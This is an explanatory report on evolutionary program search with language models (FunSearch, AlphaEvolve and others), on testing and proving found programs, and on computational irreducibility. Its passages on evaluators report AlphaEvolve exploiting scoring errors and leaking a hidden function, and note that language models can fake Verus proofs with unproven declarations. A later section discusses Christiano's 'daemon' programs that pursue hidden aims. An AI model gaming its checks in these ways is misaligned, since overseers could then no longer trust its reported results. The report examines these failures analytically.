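Google DeepMind's FunSearch has the structure of a genetic algorithm, but a language model writes the new programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three in a line. Each point has n coordinates, each equal to 0, 1 or 2. Three points are in a line if, in every coordinate, their values are all the same or all different.

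People write most of the program, and that part stays fixed. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority point that doesn't complete a line. FunSearch changes only the function that assigns priorities. A simple function might give higher priority to points with fewer 2s. The program would then choose every point without a 2, after which any further point would complete a line, so the set would have 2^n points in n dimensions. That is four points in two dimensions, the most possible, but only 256 in eight. FunSearch found a function that gives 512 points in eight dimensions, more than anyone had found before.

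The search repeats these steps:

1. Pick one of several separate subpopulations, called islands, and draw two programs from it, favouring those that score well and are short.
2. Put both in a prompt, the lower-scoring one first, labelled as versions 0 and 1. Add the opening line of version 2 and let the language model write the rest.
3. Run the new program on the chosen inputs. Discard it if it fails, takes too long or gives invalid output. Otherwise, store it on the island with its score.
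4. From time to time, empty the worst half of the islands and restart each with a copy of a top program from a surviving island.

The islands keep one early success from taking over the population, while culling lets good programs spread. The language model was Codey, a code-writing version of Google's PaLM 2, and it doesn't change during the search. Romera-Paredes and colleagues chose it for speed over quality because each result took on the order of a million samples.

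The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* reports tests of the system with parts removed. The task was to build a particular set of 3,003 vectors related to cap sets. The full system succeeded in two of five runs. It never succeeded with only one island, or when every program came from the initial prompt. The team also tried replacing the language model with random edits that inserted, deleted or altered arithmetic operations. These runs levelled off at least 240 vectors short, even after more than 50 million programs, although the team had tuned the edits with FunSearch's best programs in mind. The random edits still did better than the team had expected, which suggests that the fixed skeleton and the selection contributed substantially to the results.

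The supplement estimates that an experiment with 2 million programs takes two days of computing and costs $800 to $1,400 with StarCoder, an open model. StarCoder improved on earlier results but never found the 512-point cap set in its own five runs. A record can also take many attempts, and only 4 of 140 runs found that set. In *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, Ernest Davis (2024), a computer scientist at New York University, describes FunSearch as a genetic algorithm that uses a language model to generate mutations. He thinks the excitement about it is unwarranted and doubts that it is an especially promising way to do mathematics.

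### AlphaEvolve and cheaper successors

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses the same loop but works on entire codebases instead of one short function. Smith (2026) reports in *The Little Scientist* that it handles several programming languages, can pursue more than one score at once, and keeps its programs in a database inspired by islands. Smith also reports that it matched or beat the best known solutions on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems, and set new records on about 20%. DeepMind has not released the code, and later researchers found no published figure for the cost.

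*CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) describes an open system of the same type, so its workings are easier to inspect. The system usually chooses a parent program with probability proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so with four programs, the best is chosen 48% of the time and the others 24%, 16% and 12%. The language model is given this parent and several "inspiration" programs, and edits the parent by replacing stretches of its code. This replaces crossover, because the model can borrow an idea from another program without splicing in its text. When progress stalls, the system explores more widely for a while. CodeEvolve matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published scores on five of nine problems. On two circle-packing problems, it did so with a small open model at about a tenth of the cost of a leading commercial one.

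A more recent experiment appears to have broken records very cheaply. Sander (2026), in *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, asked Claude Fable 5.1 to improve a program that packs circles of different sizes into a square, with the largest possible sum of radii. The system kept no population of programs. Each round gave the model the current best program, its scores and a list of earlier ideas, and the model wrote a complete replacement. After 15 rounds on a home computer and $27.72 in model fees, the system had beaten ten records, and the website that keeps them accepted the results.

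Sander's table shows that the starting program had beaten all ten records before the model proposed anything. By the totals in his log, that program accounts for roughly three quarters of the final margin over the old records. The model's proposals improved the packings further, mostly in the first five rounds, which cost about $5. The later rounds cost about $23 and brought almost no improvement. For 26 and 32 circles, the two sizes where the starting program hadn't beaten the record, the search only matched the record or came very close. The experiment shows that a model can refine a solver cheaply, but the ten new records are mainly evidence that the old ones were weak.

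### Agents that experiment between evaluations

In FunSearch, the language model sees earlier programs and tries to improve on them without running the code it writes. Peng and colleagues instead put an agent on each island, a language model that can use tools over a long conversation. Before submitting a program, the agent can write experiments, run them and revise its candidate. It can't see the test cases used for the official score, so it has to write its own for the scheduling and packing tasks.

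One of these tasks is to pack items, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. Each bin has a capacity of 150, and the items range in size from 20 to 100. A standard heuristic, Best Fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. One agent simulated 400 sequences and found that 58% of the wasted space was in gaps smaller than 20, which no item can fill. It then estimated that the eventual waste in a larger gap would average only about 7 to 11 units.

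Suppose an item of size 40 arrives when one bin has 55 units left and another has 80. Best Fit puts it in the first bin and leaves a gap of 15, which is certain to be wasted. The agent's rule picks the second bin, because a gap of 40 will probably be filled later. The agent's first submission reduced the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.6% to 5.4% on the hidden cases.

Peng and colleagues also ran the same system without the experiments. On a standard set of packing problems that none of the systems had seen, it averaged between 2.9% and 4.1% excess with experiments, depending on the language model. Without them it averaged 5.1% to 5.6%, about the same as the 5.3% of FunSearch's published heuristic. Each run submitted only 90 programs and cost at most $4.50, although the experiments made it several times as expensive. Each setting had only five runs, but the advantage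 appeared with all three models and on a second task, job scheduling.

Smith got a much less favorable result from a system that imitates the scientific method. An agent had to state a hypothesis, predict the score, test its code and reconcile the prediction with the result. It wrote a program that beat a standard tool at finding short recurring patterns in DNA. Smith then compared ten versions of this loop with drawing programs independently from the same language model and keeping the best one. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat the independent draws. The full system did worse than the draws and used seven to eight times as many tokens (the units of text that models process). The best version showed the model little more than the problem and its last attempt.

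Smith concludes that such systems sample what training put into the model, then select and remix it. This conclusion goes further than his experiment supports, since he tested only one kind of task, and FunSearch could not complete its set of 3,003 vectors from the initial prompt alone. His result is also compatible with Peng's, because an agent can learn something new by running an experiment, such as where the wasted space is, but may not by writing down a prediction.

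### Proposals learned from human code

An exhaustive search of the 256 elementary rules reaches rule 30 as easily as any other. A language model trained on human code, however, mostly proposes programs like the ones people write, which Leleu and colleagues describe as restricting the search to a learned subset of programs. This restriction makes it possible to search for long programs, because almost every random string of a few hundred characters fails to run. But these systems are then no longer searching simple programs in Wolfram's sense. His objection to guided search applies especially to them, because a language model's proposals reflect the assumptions of the people whose code it was trained on.

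FunSearch's results tend strongly towards regularity. In a smaller version of the vector task, three runs found a complete set, and all three sets had the same symmetry, which fewer than 1% of complete sets have, according to the supplement. The model's training may not fully explain this, because short programs tend to produce regular output however they are written.

The code is also more familiar. The ideas in Sander's log, such as starting from a hexagonal lattice, have names that a specialist would recognise. The bin-packing rule's purpose takes a few sentences to explain, but the rule also contains a table of 13 numbers that no one derived. The agent adjusted them until its simulations improved. A program found this way can be easy to follow in outline and still contain details justified only by the program's score.

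This affects some parts of the argument about opacity more than others. The evaluator still selects programs by their results alone. An agent may give reasons for its program, since those in *AgenticEvolve* describe each program they submit, but the score doesn't depend on whether the description is true. Smith's experiment is a reason for caution about such descriptions, because requiring the agent to work through hypotheses and predictions made its work look more coherent while the results got worse.

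Wolfram's evidence that there is no shortcut to predicting what found programs do comes from very small rules, so the claim needs fresh evidence for larger programs. Even among small rules, he thinks that evolved ones often show more apparent mechanism than randomly chosen ones, which he takes as a sign that parts of their behaviour are predictable. But his complete search of the 2 billion two-colour rules showed that every pattern that lives for more than 100 steps and then dies out is intricate. In that space, the intricacy comes from requiring a long but finite life, so a different search method would not have avoided it. Whether the same holds for a long program written by a language model will depend on the task.

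A program found by guided search can have familiar variable names and still be hard to understand, because a variable called "waste" may hold something else. To find out whether people can understand these programs, someone has to study actual examples, as some people have done with FunSearch's programs.

How much this matters for oversight depends on what the program is for. FunSearch's cap-set program only has to print 512 points once. Any two points determine the third on their line, so a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the set. Nobody needs to understand the program to trust the answer. A bin-packing rule, however, has to keep making decisions about items that no one has seen yet, and its past scores don't give the same assurance about those decisions.

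## Passing the tests and doing the job

A found program can meet its specification and still not serve the purpose behind it. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such failures from people who evolve programs and designs. In one case, a search produced an optical system that met the formal specification and performed twice as well as earlier designs thought to be the best possible. But one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, because nobody had specified a sensible size.

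More often the specification is fine, and the program violates it on an input that nobody tested. Turing machines that add 1 are good for studying this, because the specification is so short that any mistake must be in the program.

### Machines that almost add 1

In his July 2026 essay on bugs, Wolfram looks at machines that seem to compute n + 1 but eventually give a wrong answer. One three-state machine is right for every number from 0 to 6 but turns 7 into 9. Another is right up to 14 but turns 15 into 20. A four-state machine, number 118050142, is right up to 62 but turns 63 into 72.

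In binary, 7 is 111, 15 is 1111 and 63 is 111111. Adding 1 to such a number means carrying through all the 1s. A correct machine leaves only zeros after the new leading 1, but these three sometimes leave stray 1s there. Wolfram's formula for the first machine's errors amounts to a 1 in place of every third zero. The machine therefore turns 7 into 1001 instead of 1000, and it goes wrong on every number that ends in 111, which is one in eight.

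The four-state machine is small enough to follow by hand. This is its table:

| State | Reads 0 | Reads 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | writes 1, moves right, goes to B | writes 0, moves left, stays in A |
| B | writes 0, moves right, goes to C | writes 0, moves left, goes to A |
| C | writes 0, moves right, goes to D | writes 0, moves left, goes to B |
| D | writes 1, moves left, stays in D | writes 0, moves right, goes to B |

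State A performs the carry. On the way back, the head crosses the first zero in state B and the second in state C. If the number ended in only one or two 1s, the head has by then moved off the right-hand end, and the answer is correct.

If there is a third zero, the head reads it in state D and turns back, writing 1s over the zeros until it reaches the leading 1, which it erases. The machine then removes the extra 1s and restores the leading 1. This detour is unnecessary but harmless, so numbers that end in three, four or five 1s also come out right.

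With six 1s, the head reads a zero in state D a second time and turns back again. The machine clears up as before, three cells at a time, and writes a 1 just to the left of each group of three. This restores the leading 1 for the first group, but for the second it puts a 1 where there should be a 0. That digit is worth 8, so the answer is 72 instead of 64. The same thing happens for every number that ends in six or more 1s, which is one number in 64.

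Wolfram checked all machines with two, three and four states to see how late a machine can first fail. The latest first failure is at 3 with two states, 15 with three and 63 with four. Machines that fail this late are very rare, but a search for machines that pass a given set of tests will keep them along with the correct ones.

### What random tests can show

Suppose a program gives a wrong answer for a fraction p of its possible inputs. A random test misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so N independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)^N.

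| Inputs that fail | Random tests | Chance that every test passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 16 | 50 | 4% |
| 1 in 64 | 50 | 46% |
| 1 in a million | 50 | 99.995% |
| 1 in a million | 1 million | 37% |

The first two rows describe the machines that first fail at 15 and at 63. Catching a fault that affects a fraction p of inputs with 95% probability takes about 3/p tests, or three million if the fault affects one input in a million.

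Well-chosen tests do much better. Anyone who understands carrying would try 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63, and these six numbers expose all three faulty machines. But choosing such tests requires knowing where faults are likely. Wolfram points out that programmers' mistakes tend to follow familiar patterns, such as counting one too many, and that modern AI systems are good at spotting them. Faults in a program found by search need not follow these patterns, because no programmer made them.

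The calculation also assumes that the program will face the same mix of inputs as the tests. Someone who wants it to fail can choose a bad input, however rare such inputs are. Nobody knows p beforehand, either. Wolfram argues that there is no limit to how rare a fault can be once programs of every size are allowed. Ordinary arithmetic has similar surprises. Every prime except 3 leaves a remainder of 1 or 2 when divided by 3. As one counts upwards, the primes with remainder 2 are more numerous almost from the start, and they first fall behind at the 23,338,590,792nd prime.

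One remedy is to look for inputs on which a program does badly instead of drawing them at random. *Robust Heuristic Algorithm Design with LLMs* (Karimi, Rouhana and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a heuristic that Microsoft uses to route network traffic. The heuristic sends small demands along their shortest paths and then routes the rest as well as possible, which works badly when many small demands use up capacity that a few large ones need. The researchers used an analysis tool to find the traffic patterns where the heuristic performed worst, then gave a language model these patterns and explanations of what had gone wrong. The model wrote separate heuristics for different kinds of traffic.

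On 1,500 held-out cases, the new heuristics' worst shortfall from the optimum was 0.5% of the original heuristic's, compared with 14% for heuristics that FunSearch found. Average performance improved too. But this was one problem on a network of 20 nodes, and the team had looked for bad cases only for the original heuristic, so the new ones may have undiscovered weak spots.

### Proving that a machine adds 1

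A proof can cover every input at once. Take the two-state adding machine from the start of this report, which carries in state A and returns in state B. Any whole number in binary, with a 0 in front if necessary, ends in a 0 followed by m 1s, where m can be zero. Adding 1 turns this ending into a 1 followed by m zeros and leaves the other digits alone. So it is enough to prove, for every m, that if the head starts in state A on the last digit of such an ending, the machine makes exactly this change and the head leaves on the right in state B.

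- **m = 0.** The machine reads a 0, writes a 1 and moves right in state B, as required.
- **From m to m + 1.** Suppose the statement is true for m, and let the number end in m + 1 ones. The machine reads the last 1, changes it to 0 and moves left, still in state A. The head is now at the end of a 0 followed by m ones. By assumption, the machine turns these digits into a 1 followed by m zeros, and the head leaves them on the right in state B. This brings it to the 0 that the machine wrote first. State B leaves that 0 alone and moves right, so the whole ending is now a 1 followed by m + 1 zeros.

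The statement is true for 0, therefore for 1, therefore for 2, and so on. To get a formal version of this proof, Wolfram wrote the tape as an algebraic expression and the machine's table as axioms, and his software derived both steps from them. For another of the two-state machines, he got a proof from a language model that checked its steps with Lean.

The same argument fails for the faulty four-state machine. Its head leaves on the right in state B, C or D, depending on m. An additional zero does no harm if the head arrives in B or C, but in D the head turns back, so the cases where it arrives in D have to be checked separately. The first, m = 3, works, but the next, m = 6, fails. Someone attempting the proof would therefore reach 63 without having tried the numbers before it.

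Wolfram nevertheless writes that "we don't get any fundamental advantage" from trying to prove a machine correct instead of running it, because either can take an unlimited amount of computation. He is right about the effort, since a faulty machine has no proof of correctness and the search for one can go on forever. No method can settle such questions for all programs.

Running a machine can show that it is faulty, but no number of correct answers can show that it is correct for every input. A proof can, which is a considerable advantage if the machine has to handle inputs nobody has seen yet. Once someone has found a proof, a computer can usually check it quickly. It therefore makes sense to look for a wrong answer and a proof at the same time, and to stop when either turns up.

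### A disordered pattern with a predictable result

Wolfram expects proofs to become unmanageably long as programs become more complicated. Yet one of his examples shows that a program can look disordered and still have a simple argument for its correctness. He considered three-colour cellular automata that double their input, so that a block of n coloured cells eventually becomes a block of 2n. Some rules work for small n and then fail, for example at n = 14, 24 or 32. One rule has not failed for any n up to 100,000, but the time its pattern takes to settle varies irregularly, and Wolfram has no argument that it will always settle.

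Another rule produces a pattern that looks just as irregular and takes roughly 9n steps to settle, but for this one Wolfram does have an argument that it must settle. Under the rule, the white border around the irregular region can only stay where it is or move inward, so the region can't spread. It could still go on changing for ever. But the cells inside have only two colours, 0 and 1, and follow elementary rule 122. The border could stop advancing for good only if every cell inside became 0. Under rule 122, any 0 next to a 1 becomes a 1, and Wolfram concludes that the 1s can never die out. The border therefore keeps moving inward until the pattern settles.

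This argument predicts almost nothing about the pattern except that it ends, but that is enough to know that the rule doubles its input. The argument is informal, but when Wolfram tried to find formal proofs for these automata, the proofs seemed to grow without limit whenever the answer wasn't obvious from the picture.

People have also proved results about programs found by guided search. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, including the mathematician Terence Tao, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. One problem was to build small Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The points lie on a grid that wraps round at its edges and has a prime number p of points along each side.

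The evaluator scored each program on many large primes. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points, which works whenever dividing p by 4 leaves a remainder of 1. For p = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points. The team then used another AI system, Deep Think, to prove formulas for the sizes of such sets. In one instance, a third system, AlphaProof, turned the proof into one that Lean could check. In four dimensions, the proofs were too difficult for AlphaProof, so the team checked them by hand.

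The search doesn't supply proofs, so they require a separate step. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) makes this point about its own use of AlphaEvolve, where mathematicians still had to get from a pattern in the test cases to a general theorem and design scores that reflected the mathematics they cared about.

### Evaluators satisfied in unintended ways

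That second task is easy to get wrong. Lehman and colleagues describe GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by mutation and selection. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a sorting program that sometimes failed, along with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it had nothing out of order. The tests didn't check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, a requirement any person would take for granted.

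Another case from the collection involved an arithmetic error in the evaluator. In 1997 Robert Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop an aircraft as it lands on a carrier. The evaluator rewarded low forces on the aircraft and its pilot. Feldt expected the problem to be difficult, but programs with almost perfect scores appeared nearly at once. They braked so violently that the force was too large for the simulator to store. The stored value rolled over to zero, so the evaluator scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

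Flaws in an evaluator matter much more in a search than they do for a single program written in good faith. If one candidate in a million satisfies a flawed evaluator by accident, a programmer is unlikely to write one, but a search through a billion candidates will find about a thousand.

Georgiev and colleagues saw what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in several of their problems. In the first one they tried, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function, and the evaluator estimated certain areas under its curve from the curve's height at a limited number of points, which can miss whatever happens between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing highly irregular functions that exploited errors in these estimates and got impossibly high scores. The team would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width, a restriction that had worked well on similar problems.

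For another problem, they compared a fast evaluator that used rounded numbers with a slower one that used exact fractions. Exact arithmetic removes the rounding errors that a search can exploit, but the search can test fewer candidates in the same time. They had less success when the evaluation relied on a cheap language model. The model was supposed to answer simple questions about a hidden function without revealing it, but the search found ways of asking that made it reveal the function. Restricting the model to yes or no stopped the leaks, but many of the answers were wrong.

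People could recognise Feldt's landings and the impossible scores because they were too good, but a program can also fail without any such warning. One of the 67 problems, from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that cover an n × n grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. The prompt asked for a program that works for every n, but the evaluator tested only values of n that are perfect squares, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found programs that gave the best possible answer for every perfect square. One of these programs performed inconsistently on other values of n, which its scores could not have revealed.

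A stricter evaluator might demand a proof, but a proof checker can accept a worthless one. *TLA-Verus* (2026) describes this problem in Verus, a tool that checks proofs about programs. Verus lets people declare some facts without proving them, because a proof may have to rely on hardware or outside code. If a language model writes the proof, it can declare the thing it was supposed to prove, or a contradiction from which everything follows, and Verus will report no errors. The system in *TLA-Verus* therefore rejects any submission that changes the original task or adds a declaration of this kind. These checks don't establish whether the people who set the task stated it correctly.

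### Does it help to prefer the shortest program?

If many programs pass the tests, one could keep the shortest, because a short program may have less room for hidden exceptions. The adding machines give this idea some support. If a two-state machine is right for 0, 1, 2 and 3, it is right for every number. With four states, one would need to test up to 63 for the same assurance.

This works because a correct two-state machine exists. When a correct program has to be longer, a preference for short programs can lead the search to a wrong one. For example, a search for a program that recognises leap years might use tests drawn from the years 1901 to 2099. "Divisible by 4" passes all of them. The real rule also excludes years divisible by 100 but not by 400, such as 2100, so it takes a longer program, which the search would discard in favour of the shorter one.

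Wolfram makes the same point in general terms. He expects that low-level programs, such as Turing machines, can be shorter if some errors are allowed, because a computation that roughly fits a task is easier to find than one that fits exactly. He doesn't expect this in a language whose basic operations suit the task, and says that in his own Wolfram Language the short program is usually the one that does what people want. That is his experience with his own product, but the reasoning is plausible. If a language had a built-in test for leap years, the correct program would also be the shortest.

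*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports a more serious example. One task asked for a program that simulates the flow of a fluid, which normally means dividing space into a grid and computing the flow from cell to cell. The evaluator gave full marks to a 134-line program that had no grid. The program only evaluated the exact solutions printed in the specification, and it always reported zero error for one of the accuracy checks. The three strongest candidates used real numerical methods, but a search that favoured short programs would have tended to choose the 134-line program over them.

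### Could the smallest circuit have another aim?

The faulty programs described so far are just wrong on some inputs. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a stranger possibility in *Open question*, a 2018 post. Suppose someone searches for a program that has made good predictions in the past and uses it to make new ones. The search might find a program that pursues some aim of its own, and that predicts well only because good predictions have served that aim so far. In new circumstances, it might predict badly on purpose. Christiano called such a program a "daemon", and asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be one.

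He suspected not. A circuit here is a network of simple logic gates, such as AND and OR. If part of the circuit computes whether predicting well would serve its aim, and the answer is always yes, one could replace that part with "yes". The new circuit would be smaller and would solve the problem equally well, so the original wasn't the smallest. He had no proof, and he saw that one would be hard to construct, because the reasoning might be too entangled with the rest of the circuit for anyone to find an efficient way to remove it. A commenter replied that this may not matter, since the argument requires only that a smaller circuit exists.

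Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, objected with an example from evolution. Natural selection favours reproduction, but humans want things that used to lead to it, such as tasty food and friends. The smallest circuit that reproduces as well as humans do might also pursue these things directly, because that takes less computation than working out each time what would lead to more offspring. It would then keep pursuing them even where they no longer helped it reproduce. Christiano accepted the point. His argument applies at most to a program that performs well as a means to some further end, and not to one whose aim happened to go along with good performance.

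Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, proposed a counterexample that goes further. The smallest circuit for a task might work by learning, searching for a model that fits the data it is given and then using that model to answer. Even if every gate in the circuit were necessary, the model it finds could be a daemon. Christiano came to regard this as "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question. The exchange was theoretical, and nobody in it had an actual circuit to examine.

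How we measure a program's size also matters. A ten-line program can repeat a loop a billion times, but a circuit needs a separate gate for every operation, so its size reflects the work it does. Christiano's hope applied to programs that do little work. A search for the shortest program is closer to preferring short descriptions, which he thought would clearly lead to daemons if taken far enough.

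After Hubinger's argument, he still suggested a way that the smallest circuits might be made safe. If there were a safe way to search, people who understood why it was safe could reward circuits for using it in their internal searches too. He thought it "totally unclear" whether this would work. If Hubinger is right, someone who has the smallest circuit for a task still needs to find out whether it runs a search of its own and, if so, how that search chooses among candidates.

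## Computational irreducibility

The proof that a machine adds 1 is a kind of shortcut, because it gives the answer for every input without running the machine. Wolfram thinks most programs with complicated behaviour have no shortcut, and this is his main reason for expecting people not to understand them. The idea is easier to see by comparing an elementary cellular automaton that has a shortcut with another that seems to have none.

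### Rule 90 and rule 30

Rule 90 ignores the centre cell and sets each new cell to left XOR right. From one black cell it gives:

```
start    0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0
step 1   0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0
step 2   0 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0
step 3   0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0
step 4   0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0
step 5   0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0
step 6   1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

Suppose someone wants the value of the cell two places to the right of the centre at step 6. If they have filled in every row down to step 5, they can use the cells one and three places to the right of the centre in that row. These are 0 and 1, so the new cell is 0 XOR 1 = 1.

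They could also use a formula. If the rule added the two neighbours instead of taking their XOR, the rows would be those of Pascal's triangle, with a gap after each entry. XOR is addition that keeps track only of whether the total is odd. The cell d places to the right of the centre at step t is therefore white if t + d is odd, and otherwise has the colour

C(t, k) mod 2, where k = (t + d)/2.

C(t, k) is a binomial coefficient, the number of ways to choose k things from t, and "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. Here t = 6 and d = 2, so k = 4. There are 15 ways to choose 4 things from 6, and 15 is odd, so the cell is black.

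For later rows the formula saves a lot of work. C(t, k) is odd exactly when the binary form of t has a 1 in every place where the binary form of k does. At step 1,000,000, the cell 48,576 places to the right of the centre has k = 524,288, which is 2^19. The binary form of 1,000,000 has a 1 in the 2^19 place, so the cell is black. Running the rule that far would take about a trillion cell updates.

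The same method works for any starting row, because the pattern rule 90 produces from several black cells is the XOR of the patterns it produces from each cell alone. Rule 30 doesn't have this property, because its formula contains an OR. Two adjacent black cells become 1101 after one step of rule 30, whereas the XOR of their separate patterns is 1001.

Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for rule 30, but one may still exist. Someone who didn't know about Pascal's triangle might have thought that rule 90 had no shortcut either. Small savings are always possible. For example, one could work out in advance what rule 30 does to every block of cells in ten steps, and then look up ten steps at a time. A meaningful definition of irreducibility therefore has to rule out savings that keep growing as the run gets longer.

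### The Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram's general argument for irreducibility starts from his Principle of Computational Equivalence. In his 2002 book, which Foundalis quotes in *Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence*, he says that "almost all" processes that are not "obviously simple" perform computations of "equivalent sophistication". Roughly, almost every system either behaves in an obviously simple way or can compute as much as any computer.

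Wolfram argues for computational irreducibility by treating prediction as a computation, whether a person does it with equations or a supercomputer does it. If the predictor is no more sophisticated than the system, he argues, it can't in general reach the answer before the system does.

This argument has a gap, because two systems that can compute the same things may do so at very different speeds. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) fills part of the gap with a theorem about universal Turing machines, which can run any other machine's program with little slowdown. Making a universal machine much faster on every program would make every computation faster. But some problems provably take more than n² steps on an input of length n, whatever the method, and can be solved in only slightly more. So no one can speed up a universal machine on every program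 by more than a factor of about log² n. Individual programs might still have shortcuts, as one that runs rule 90 does.

The principle is a hypothesis. It does not exactly define "obviously simple" or "equivalent sophistication", so nobody could prove it in its present form, and "almost all" allows for exceptions.

In his 2002 *Book Review* of *A New Kind of Science*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected that the principle expressed what he thought theoretical computer scientists already believed. This counts against its novelty but, if anything, makes it more likely to be true. He also objected that the known tiny universal machines need their input encoded in an extremely complicated way. A short program might therefore be universal but useless for a problem stated in the ordinary way, such as multiplying matrices.

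Aaronson also doubted that anyone could analyse all the two-colour machines with up to five states. Nobody then knew how long such a machine could run from a blank tape before stopping, and the longest known run was 47,176,870 steps. In 2024 a group of volunteers proved that this is the maximum, so they got further than he expected. But they considered only the blank tape, whereas a machine that computes a function has to handle every input.

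### What people have proved about rule 110

The strongest results concern rule 110, which turns a white cell black if the cell to its right is black, turns a black cell white if both its neighbours are black, and leaves all other cells unchanged. Matthew Cook (not the Cook of the reactor example), who worked for Wolfram, proved that this rule is universal and published the full proof in 2004.

In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) describes how to make the rule imitate a Turing machine. The starting row has a central part, with one pattern repeating forever to its left and another to its right. Together, these encode the machine and its tape. Small structures then travel through the row, and their collisions carry out the steps of a "tag system", which removes symbols from the front of a string and adds others at the end. Tag systems can imitate any Turing machine.

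The running time of the original rule 110 construction grew exponentially because it relied on an older method that wrote the tape's contents in unary, where the number 1,000 takes 1,000 marks instead of ten binary digits. Aaronson pointed out that this slowdown prevented people from proving that certain questions about rule 110 are hard. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods removed the exponential slowdown in 2006.

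*The complexity of small universal Turing machines* (Neary and Woods, 2011) explains that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, which means that any problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into a question about what rule 110 does after t steps. Running the rule takes about t² cell updates on one processor, or t steps if every cell has its own processor. A drastic shortcut would use many processors and take a number of steps that grows only like a power of log t. For t = 1,000,000, log t is about 20 (in base 2), and its square is about 400. If such a shortcut existed for rule 110, one would exist for every problem that can be solved in polynomial time. Most computer scientists think that not all of these problems have such shortcuts, but nobody has proved it.

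*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) interprets rule 110's universality as showing that one has to simulate each step in sequence, "without shortcuts". That goes beyond what has been proved. A modest shortcut could still exist, such as a method that takes t^1.5 updates on a single processor. A similar proof for simulated gases, in *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete*, does not rule out a parallel method that predicts the state after t steps in about √t steps, or 1,000 instead of a million.

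P-complete automata can even have large shortcuts. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) constructs automata designed to simulate a Turing machine slowly, for instance by taking n³ steps to simulate n steps of the machine. Predicting such an automaton is P-complete, but when the starting row encodes the machine, anyone who recognised the encoding could run the machine directly and finish much sooner.

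Neither result applies to typical starting rows. Universality means that for any computation, some starting row makes rule 110 carry it out, so no method can decide for every row whether a particular pattern will ever appear. P-completeness means that some starting rows are as hard to predict as any polynomial-time problem. Both proofs use carefully constructed rows. *Majority-Vote Cellular Automata, Ising Dynamics, and P-Completeness* does the same for other rules, by building logic circuits into the starting conditions. A row chosen at random is very unlikely to encode such a construction, and the row with one black cell doesn't contain the repeating patterns that Cook's proof uses. Prediction could be easy for nearly all rows without contradicting either theorem.

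Aaronson gives the example of deciding whether a final row of n cells in rule 110 came from a suitable starting row exactly t steps earlier. This problem is usually easy. There are 2^n possible starting rows, and each leads to one final row, so a final row has one possible starting row on average. For most final rows, one can therefore work backwards, keep a short list of candidates and check each one. The problem runs the rule in reverse, so it doesn't show that forward prediction is easy too, but it does show how a problem can be hard in special cases and easy in most.

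Wolfram thinks simple starting rows are no exception. He argues that a pattern grown from a very simple start will often contain blocks corresponding to essentially all possible starting conditions, so whatever those conditions would produce also appears somewhere inside it. If he is right about rule 110, the pattern grown from a single black cell contains the special cases. The universality proof doesn't establish this, so it remains a conjecture.

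### An exact definition

People often define an irreducible process as one whose nth state can't be reached without going through all the earlier ones. Zwirn and Delahaye point out that this is too strict if taken literally, because one can always make a trivial change to the states, run the changed process, and undo the change at the end.

Rule 135, for example, is rule 30 with black and white exchanged. To find the colour of rule 30's middle cell at step n, one could run rule 135 from a white cell on a black background and reverse the final colour. This calculation never produces rule 30's own rows, so rule 30 would not be irreducible by the literal definition, even though nobody would call the calculation a shortcut.

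Their revised definition allows for such disguises. Let f(n) be the quantity of interest, such as the colour of the middle cell at step n. Among the programs that write out f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n), one is the fastest. Another program is an approximation of it if, while running, it produces data from which a fixed procedure can recover f(1), f(2) and the rest in order, each in much less time than the fastest program spends on an average step. The function f is irreducible if every program that computes it is such an approximation.

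They then prove that an irreducible function has no faster method. By definition, any program that computes f produces the disguised values along the way. Modifying it to recover and write out each value as it goes adds negligible time, so the resulting listing program takes about as long as the original. Since no listing program is substantially faster than the fastest one, the original program can't be either.

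The definition easily allows for exchanging the colours of rule 30's middle cell, because reversing one colour takes only one step. It works less well for whole rows. If simulating n rows takes about n² updates, the allowance is the average per row, about n. Exchanging the colours of row n takes about 2n steps, so this trivial change would again count as a way round.

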